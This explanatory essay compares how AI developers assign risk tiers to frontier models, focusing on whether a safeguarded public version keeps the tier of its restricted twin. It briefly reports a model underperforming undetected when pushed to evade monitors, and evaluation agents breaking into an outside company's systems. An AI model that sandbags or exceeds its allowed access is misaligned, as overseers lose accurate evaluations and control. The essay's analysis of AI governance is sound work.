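# Risk tiers for frontier AI models, and whether a safeguarded version keeps the tier of the model it is built on

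## What a risk tier is, and what it is attached to

AI companies and governments sort the most capable AI models into risk tiers, which determine what protections a model needs and who may use it. In June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its *System Card* (2026), the technical document accompanying the release, describes as two configurations of one model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale to everyone and made Mythos 5 available to members of Project Glasswing, a program for vetted defenders of important software and infrastructure. The program had roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Do the two configurations belong in one risk tier or two?

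If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both go in the top tier, rules meant for a dangerous hacking tool will apply to a product that most customers use for coding and office work. If Fable 5 goes lower, a developer can move any dangerous model down a tier by putting filters in front of it, and safety then depends on how well the filters work. The US government had to choose that same month. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that US export controls covered both versions, and that both were back on the market by July 1. The same question applies to the second and third pairs, which followed in September and November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) still describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model.

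### The model and what surrounds it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. Customers of Fable 5 never get the file and instead use a deployed product, in which the weights run in a data center behind an app or a programming interface, with instructions, filters, logs and account rules around them. The company can change any of those surroundings without changing the weights.

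Safeguards are all the measures that limit misuse of a model without making it less capable. Some are in the weights, because training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, monitoring and access checks work outside the weights. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In Fable 5 they mainly cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they block something, a weaker model can answer instead, which is known as fallback. Monitoring means keeping records of use and searching them for abuse, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on both versions for 30 days for this purpose. Access checks determine who can use a version.

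These safeguards need different kinds of proof. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a developer relying on refusals has to show that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help from the model. A developer relying on monitoring has to show that the monitoring will catch these users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A developer relying on access checks has to show that the people who get access will not use the model for serious harm.

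Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so they also share the trained refusals. Mythos 5 therefore has some safeguards, though Anthropic's descriptions are inconsistent on this point. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September pair first describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" and a few pages later as having none. The model without safeguards is the "helpful-only" version, which exists during training and which Anthropic uses for some of its tests of dangerous abilities.

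A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Many jailbreaks work only for one narrow kind of request, and the next kind takes fresh effort. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or piece of surrounding software that lets a user work with the model as though it had no safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule these out completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Jailbreaks are the main reason the opening question is hard, because an unvetted person who finds a universal one for Fable 5 has something at least as powerful as Mythos 5.

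### Dual use and uplift

Cybersecurity safeguards are harder to write because attackers and defenders mostly ask for the same things. Suppose a model finds that a certain program mishandles an overlong file name. The program's owner can use that finding to write a repair, but an intruder can use it to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Both uses begin with the same search for flaws, which is what people in the field mean by dual use. TechSpot reported that organizations with early access to an earlier Mythos model had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. An attacker with the same access could have searched for flaws in other people's systems.

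A safeguard that blocks an intruder will often block the owner too, which is why a restricted version exists. It's also why limiting that version to a small group has a drawback. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organizations hardly changes anything for the industry, whereas general access lets defenders work as fast as their attackers. Deciding what to block is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic has already changed its rules. Since September, any user has been able to have the public version look for flaws in source code, but its classifiers still block requests to write exploits.

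Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the best tools otherwise available. A model that repeats what a search engine would have returned gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. The measured uplift depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. In its launch announcement, Anthropic compares the model with other sources of information, such as search engines. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

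If a model is rated against today's tools, its rating can fall without any change in the model, because an attacker gains little from it once an equally skilled model is free to download. A rating against a fixed early baseline doesn't change when rivals catch up.

### Three things that go by the name of tier

A capability tier is a level that somebody assigns to a model for what it can do when its safeguards are out of the way. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Filters don't enter into that definition. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, known ones and novel ones. Another concerns AI systems that might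 sabotage high-stakes work, and the last concerns the automation of research. Cyberattack is not among the four, which is a little surprising given what Mythos 5 is for. (Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, with tiers of its own, for its legal duties in places such as California and the European Union.)

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for a release's safeguards. OpenAI's Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report covers the protections. An internal committee reads both before estimating the residual risk. Anthropic's policy has a similar notion, the "leftover risk" after mitigations. Residual risk is much less stable than capability, because publishing a good jailbreak raises a product's residual risk without any change to the model's weights.

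Fable 5 combines a high capability rating with a low risk rating. The capability rating belongs to the underlying model, which Anthropic treats as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The risk rating takes into account protections that include classifiers, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. With these in place, Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk in this category as "low but still not negligible". Both ratings are the company's own, and the low risk rating is only as reliable as the protections it depends on. Anthropic also finds it hard to judge whether the model reaches the CB-1 threshold, and treats it as if it does out of caution.

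"Mythos-class" is a product class, not a risk tier, and it matches none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic uses the name for models more capable than its Opus line. Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5 are both Mythos-class. They cost the same, and in Anthropic's early data more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, so most Fable 5 customers were getting what a Mythos 5 user would have got.

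Even so, the commercial label partly serves as a risk label. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that Mythos-class models had reached a threshold where they present significant risks. Its 30-day rule on keeping records applies to the whole class, so the guarded version has the same status as the restricted one under that rule.

Anthropic's documents often refer to "ASL-3", short for AI Safety Level 3. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company introduced these levels as names for sets of required protections, though they can be mistaken for grades of the models themselves. Saying that a model has ASL-3 safeguards describes how it is protected and doesn't specify what it can do.

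### What carries the tier

Whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong in the same risk tier depends on whether a tier applies to the weights, the version, the deployment or the user group.

If the tier is attached to the weights, the two products share it, regardless of their classifiers. This is the natural choice for rules about theft, because a thief can copy the weights without the classifiers. The weights therefore need the same protection in both products.

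A version is the weights together with a particular set of safeguards. On this reading, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are different versions, and there are more than two. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. The launch announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so a rule that names "Mythos 5" might or might not cover it. It also poses a different danger from the version the Glasswing partners have, so a single tier for "Mythos 5" would cover two rather different risks.

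A deployment is a version running in a particular setting, and the setting can matter even when the version is the same. In the ordinary Fable 5 apps, a blocked request goes automatically to the weaker Opus model. In June, a blocked request made through the programming interface for software developers failed by default, unless the developer had set up a fallback.

Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a human to review, is a harder case. It runs on the restricted version, yet every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, including those outside the vetting program for cyber work, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the tier is attached to the version, Claude Security belongs with Mythos. If the tier is attached to the deployment,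 there is a decent case for a lower one, because these customers can use the model only through a tool built for repair. A change in deployment can also justify a higher tier. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that has already passed its assessment may need another if the company starts letting customers retrain it or releases the weights.

A tier can also be attached to a group of users. The same version with the same settings is less dangerous among 200 vetted organizations than among the general public, and OpenAI accepts trust in users as one of the grounds for releasing a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners. A tier of this kind specifies who may use the model, but not what the model could do if other people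 gained access. That still matters because a vetted organization's passwords can be stolen.

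## How laboratories assign a capability tier

Laboratories follow much the same sequence of steps to assign a capability tier. Staff describe how someone could do great harm with a model, specify the ability that would make it possible, and test for that ability. They then ask experts to review the results and pass everything to a named group that decides the tier. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers all of these steps. OpenAI followed them in August and September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed in its highest cyber tier.

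### From threat model to decision

OpenAI begins by choosing which dangers to track. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an ability if there is a plausible path from it to harm on that scale, tests can measure it, nobody could have done the same harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Cybersecurity meets these criteria, but political persuasion doesn't, so OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025.

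For each tracked area, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. In cybersecurity, attackers can run only so many operations at once, and OpenAI worries that a model that removed this limit could multiply existing attacks and give attackers an advantage over defenders. The High threshold describes a model that removes the limit by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

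The Critical threshold is about unprecedented attacks, and a model can reach it in either of two ways. It may find flaws and build working zero-day exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened, critical, real-world systems, with tools but no human help. Or it may take a broad goal, devise a new way of attacking hardened targets and carry out the attack from start to finish. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defenses that make its flaws difficult to use. Neither threshold contains a number, so OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many".

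OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance, for each test, a score that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. If a model stays below those scores, the company may stop testing. If it doesn't, or if the results are hard to interpret, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", in which human experts or outside laboratories examine the model for longer. The scores inform the decision but don't settle it, because a test can be badly built or too easy.

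The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the results in the Capabilities Report. It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It then makes a recommendation about safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore grades its own models, although it may bring in outsiders for some of the evidence. There is also disagreement about who does the groundwork. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says that the team remains.

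A High rating obliges OpenAI to secure the model against theft and to have safeguards against misuse in place before release. For cyber models, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before using it widely inside the company. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. If a rival released a model of the same tier with weaker safeguards, OpenAI could, under certain conditions, lower its own requirements without changing its model's tier. One condition is that its requirements stay stricter than the rival's.

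A footnote in OpenAI's framework covers models derived from one that didn't cross the High threshold. When OpenAI compresses or retrains such a model, or trains a smaller model on its outputs, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. The footnote has no corresponding rule for models derived from one that did cross the threshold, which is the case that matters for Fable 5 and similar products.

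### The version that goes into the test

Which version of a model should the testers use? If they test the public product, its refusals will drag the scores down, and they will learn more about the filters than about the model. OpenAI's rule is to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, even if engineers have to make a separate variant for the purpose. Testers also use the strongest settings and the best available scaffold, meaning the software and tools around the model that let it work on long tasks. If OpenAI means to release the weights, they should retrain the model too, as an attacker would. The aim is to come close to what a determined attacker could get out of it. (OpenAI's first framework, of 2023, scored models both before and after mitigation, and Meta's lets safeguards affect the rating.)

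Even a result obtained this way is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone may later build a better scaffold, or let the model run longer, and find an ability the testers missed.

A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the choice of version can matter. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down, and a score of 80% would suggest High capability. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. A laboratory that relied on the raw score would have concluded that the model fell short on this test, even though that score largely reflected the model's training to refuse.

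Counting every refusal as a success surely overstates Astra's ability, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. This is less cautious and assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version on the tests of Critical biological ability. That version scored lower than the ordinary one on one protein-prediction test (0.35 against 0.40), and OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores.

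In cybersecurity, the published figures come from a version with fewer restrictions than the public product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a setting for verified defenders, rather than for the default product. On tasks that call for a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% in the default setting and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue still blocks a good deal of offensive work, so the published results may somewhat understate what the underlying model can do. This hardly affects the rating of a model already in the top tier, but it would matter for one just below a threshold.

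A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Under its framework, OpenAI must either find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without the monitors noticing, in tests where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The evidence comes largely from tests of this kind, so it shows what Astra can do when told to, not how often it would do so unprompted. Still, the finding weakens the lower ratings more than the Critical one, because a model that can hide an ability still can't fake a working exploit. Astra's ratings in biology and AI research both rest partly on things it failed to do.

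### When a laboratory can't rule a tier out

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments. All its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at the High tier.

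In precautionary designation, a laboratory treats a model as belonging to a tier because it can't rule out that the model belongs there. A model that fails a task much easier than the dangerous one probably can't do the dangerous one either, provided it was trying. If it passes, the laboratory no longer has that evidence of safety, but it hasn't shown that the model is dangerous, because the easier task is only a stand-in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on the company's legal duties, likewise says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

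That zone has grown as models have improved faster than the tests. In biology, for example, Astra exceeded the indicative score on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. On the fourth, Astra fell short even with its refusals counted as successes. OpenAI still treats it as High, and says that laboratory studies with human participants might change that conclusion. Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

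OpenAI also applied its High cyber tier as a precaution. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

I think the case for precaution is strong when the cost of waiting for proof is a catastrophe.

 

Assigning tiers as a precaution makes them less informative. Two models can both be rated High, one because it has demonstrably automated attacks and the other because its testers had no questions hard enough to rule that out. A precautionary tier is also difficult to remove, since removing it would require the missing evidence of safety.

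OpenAI restricted its work on Astra before the model had a final rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, encrypted and locked down the weights, and began to monitor every use in which the model could act through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

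### The evidence for Critical

On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, after previously saying that it could not rule out that tier. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was the most striking figure, but it is also the weakest part of the evidence.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the fix, and has to build an attack. The benchmark awards credit for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model has five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort setting.

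But these flaws are old, and descriptions of some of them were probably in Astra's training data. In one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from the following year, and broke in with that. OpenAI concedes that such recall may have inflated the score. The score is also limited as evidence about the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws, because ExploitBench gives the model a known one.

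OpenAI therefore built its own set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text to do it. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. These results are better evidence because Astra couldn't have remembered flaws that weren't public when its training data ended.

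Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, gave a similar result. Its 22 targets are programs that run code, read files or control outgoing network traffic, inspired by those in OpenAI's internal systems. The software's makers knew of only one of the flaws in them. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

The expert-led tests come closest to the written threshold. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, some standard research tools and a goal, and let it run with up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to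 that release, which took another 12 hours. Opening a single web file in the browser let the attacker run commands on the computer.

Astra took no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI's September 1 post says Astra did this by combining several new flaws into one attack, whereas the system card says it found several and used one.

An outside test gives some reason to doubt that two products amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, a security laboratory, had Astra attack real software and hardware in 226 challenges. Astra solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published this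 result next to its own and kept the Critical rating. The rating seems reasonable, particularly as all these results are lower bounds, but it depends on how one reads "hardened", and a stricter reader could have stopped at "cannot rule out".

Irregular's results on longer attacks were stronger. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-step offensive tasks, Astra solved nine at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the older model. These tasks are relevant to the second way of reaching Critical, in which a model carries out a whole attack given only a broad goal. But OpenAI doesn't report how well defended the targets were, so the result doesn't help settle the argument about "hardened" targets.

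The rating applies to Astra, not to the whole GPT-6 family. Later in September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had trained with the same types of data and methods. It tested them separately and rated both High in cybersecurity. A shared brand name therefore does not determine a model's tier. Fable and Mythos are a different case because they share their weights.

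### Releasing a Critical model under version 2

OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, two days after the designation. Version 2 of the framework seems to forbid that. At the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

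On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as under way. Astra came out two weeks later under the old version.

Development did not halt completely either. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to a separate incident. In July, agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company wanted to secure its research environment. Astra was not involved. In response to the possible Critical rating, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of the new security rules. It held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once the new requirements were in place.

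OpenAI justified the release by citing a different passage in the same framework, which requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards met this standard. A public summary of the report omits details that might help attackers.

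None of the announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 sets out a general Critical standard against which an outsider could check Astra or the next model. In OpenAI's defense, the instruction is to halt until it has "specified" the safeguards, which does not require publishing them, so one could fairly regard the August controls as the specification. A complete halt would also have stopped the safety training and testing that made the model less dangerous. But OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needs while it had one waiting for release, which is the situation that writing the rule in advance was meant to avoid.

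OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite yet. Its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. At the end of September the company published guidelines for one stage of training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quoted it as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On November 10 the newest entries in OpenAI's *Safety*, the company's list of safety posts, included a tool for stopping AI workloads and a cybersecurity model, but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, covers protections from research to public release, which is roughly what the rewrite is supposed to cover. Version 2 therefore seems to remain in force, including its instruction to halt, even though a Critical model is on sale.

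### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, which required stronger protections for more capable models. The company promised to pause if a model reached a new level before the protections were ready. The 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy is instead built around the four capability thresholds. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it drops the earlier blanket promise to pause.

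Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Fable 5 has no cyber tier to inherit from Mythos 5. OpenAI does have a cyber tier and has put Astra in it, which raises the question of whether the public version of Astra is still a Critical model. Anthropic instead restricts its models' cyber abilities release by release, as with the classifiers on Fable 5 and the vetting for Project Glasswing. These restrictions may well be as strict as any of OpenAI's, but they don't follow from a written threshold, so it's harder to predict what Anthropic will do with the next model. The only rating that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 clearly share is the precautionary one for known chemical and biological weapons.

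Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce that risk. The definition therefore excludes safeguards, as OpenAI's does. A model reaches the cyber uplift level when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This level is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, because a model can reach it without finding unknown flaws or working alone.

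Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level, so that a model should cross it some time before becoming dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in 2025, but the company judged that it had not reached the level itself. The threshold lets the company start preparing safeguards without putting the model in the higher tier as a precaution. When a model reaches a level, the company must secure the weights and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. A governance body must approve the safety case before external release.

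### OpenAI's second set of tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation, but the new document has its own numbered tiers, including three for cyber offense.

A Tier 1 model is about as helpful as public resources, or gives material technical help with attacks that use known methods. This tier has no counterpart in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because in 2025 OpenAI deleted the "low" and "medium" levels, which it had not used in its decisions. The definition of Tier 2 largely repeats the framework's High threshold and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organizations. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, so Astra would presumably belong there.

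The two documents differ more in their thresholds for a disaster. The legal one covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars in losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI also uses the tiers differently in the two documents. Under the legal framework, no tier halts development. The company reviews the tier, adds a safety margin, and assesses whether the risk remaining with safeguards in place is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk.

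| Framework | What it measures for cyber | Version that counts | What the tier triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: High | Automation of attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or of finding and exploiting relevant flaws | A version with almost no safety refusals, at full strength | Security for the weights, and misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: Critical | Unaided zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets | The same | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
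| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: Tiers 1 to 3 | From help at the level of public resources up to the Critical definition | The tier describes the model's capability; the residual risk includes safeguards | No deployment while the residual risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold; the four thresholds cover weapons, sabotage and automated research | A helpful-only version for some tests | Protections for the risk concerned; cyber limits come from release decisions |
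| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Uplift in high-impact attacks, enough to add severe expected harm | The model without mitigations, by definition | Security for the weights, and an approved safety case before external release |

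## Whether safeguards should count when the tier is set

GPT-6 Astra does far worse on exploit tasks with its default safeguards than in the setting for verified defenders, and either result could be used to set its tier. OpenAI and Meta both counted safeguards at first when setting tiers. OpenAI stopped in April 2025, and Meta largely did the same a year later.

### Scoring a model after its safeguards

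OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave a model two scores in each risk category, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. For the "pre-mitigation" score, testers were to use the base model and copies they had trained for the misuse in question, with no safeguards. For the "post-mitigation" score, they were to repeat the tests on a version with safeguards in place. A scorecard showed both scores. In OpenAI's sample scorecard, which used invented results, a model fell from medium to low in autonomy because the safeguarded version could no longer string actions together or acquire resources.

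The post-mitigation score determined whether OpenAI could release a model: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI could keep developing a model that scored "high" after mitigation, but not one that scored "critical". OpenAI (2025) still described this as its rule in a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris. The pre-mitigation score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights.

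OpenAI counted very different measures as mitigation, including trained refusals, cuts to the training data and release to trusted users only. Cutting the training data makes the model itself less capable, but vetting users doesn't change its answers. Rerunning the same tests after vetting would therefore have produced the same score, and OpenAI would have had to use its own judgment to lower it.

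In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk tiers. A high-risk model gave significant uplift toward a catastrophe without making one possible by itself. Meta marked the high tier "Do not release", but told its staff to "Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels". It could release models in the moderate tier.

Meta defined a critical model, its top tier, as one that would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to catastrophe. Its table of tiers added the condition that the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context", so good enough safeguards kept a model out of that tier. Meta said it wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone".

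Under this wording, a model that could enable a catastrophe was neither critical nor high if Meta believed it could mitigate the risk. The added condition kept it out of the critical tier, and the high tier covered only models that could not enable any such scenario. (Meta defined critical without the condition in another passage, so this may be loose drafting.) Much therefore depended on the quality of the mitigations. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, found Meta's examples of mitigations unpromising. They included fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening and releasing a model in stages.

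### Fixing the tier by capability

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score, so safeguards can no longer lower the tier. Before release, a High model needs "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". In the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, give evidence that the safeguards work, and estimate the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it added safeguards and kept the tier at Critical.

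OpenAI made the change mainly because it expected its models to become dangerous soon. Until then, according to the company, its most advanced models could not pose severe risks even without safeguards, so it had been able to rely on their limitations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". In the change log, OpenAI added that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

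*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new version, calls the old method "totally inadequate" because safeguards mostly work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question and fail when a user jailbreaks the model. This criticism is a little unfair, since OpenAI told testers in the 2023 text to look for the worst known case after mitigation too. But the tests were designed to measure ability, and refusals distort them, as they did in Astra's biology test.

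The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the change "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but "not a functional change", since under both versions OpenAI can release a High model once safeguards have dealt with the risk.

That seems right, but OpenAI did lose a useful written standard for release. In 2023, safeguards had to bring a model down to medium risk, which in cybersecurity meant, roughly, a tool that makes skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks. OpenAI has since deleted that level, and must decide for each release what it means for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a standard like this could fit any level of danger. OpenAI could have made the tier more reliable without making the test for release vaguer.

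OpenAI's promised rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may change the rules again, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions no plan to let safeguards count toward the tier.

### Meta's current framework

On April 7, 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which a risk threshold is an assessment of overall risk "before mitigation". Two named executives assign the threshold based on tests without safeguards, and it determines how Meta must protect the model's weights. Meta assesses residual risk later, in a separate step. The instruction for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the one for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". For both, Meta must reduce the risk of a release to that of a moderate-risk model, so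 it has kept the kind of target that OpenAI gave up.

Meta still gives safeguards some role in setting the tier. One route to the critical tier still requires that Meta cannot mitigate the risk, so a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe now falls back to the high tier if Meta can mitigate its risk. This is a much smaller problem than the gap in the 2025 version, because the high tier also requires controls on access to the weights.

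In cybersecurity, Meta also sets the rating "for the given deployment scenario". It gives a model extra training before testing only if it plans to let outsiders retrain it, for example by publishing the weights. The same weights could therefore have a higher cyber rating when released for download than when offered through an app, even before Meta counts safeguards such as classifiers.

Meta is also unusual in having a written rule about when a modified model keeps the tier of the model it is built on. If Meta makes a minor change that increases a model's dangerous capabilities, such as light retraining or a new tool, it presumes that the result will "inherit the same risk threshold as the underlying model", with at least equivalent mitigations. Meta doesn't need this rule for a safeguarded version, because it sets the threshold without considering classifiers, so adding them doesn't change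 it.

### Why the tier shouldn't fall when safeguards go on

Suppose safeguards count when the tier is set, and every High model must have classifiers. Once a developer adds them, the model's tier falls to Medium and the requirement no longer applies. If the developer then switches them off, the model is High again and must have them.

Developers probably wouldn't switch back and forth like this, but the same thing can happen in more realistic ways. The developer of a Medium model has no duty to keep testing its classifiers against new jailbreaks, or to tell anyone when the classifiers stop working. If the tier stays High, the developer still has that duty and is plainly in breach of it if its classifiers fail.

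Counting safeguards when the tier is set can also weaken protection against theft. Meta's 2025 table limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts. If filters on the public product kept the model out of the critical tier, that limit no longer applied, even though anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

This argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's 2023 framework, though, because the circularity arises only when a developer discards the higher, pre-mitigation score. Under that framework, a high pre-mitigation score required safeguards, and the post-mitigation score was a check on whether they worked. However good the safeguards were, the high score stayed on the scorecard and OpenAI still had to protect the weights.

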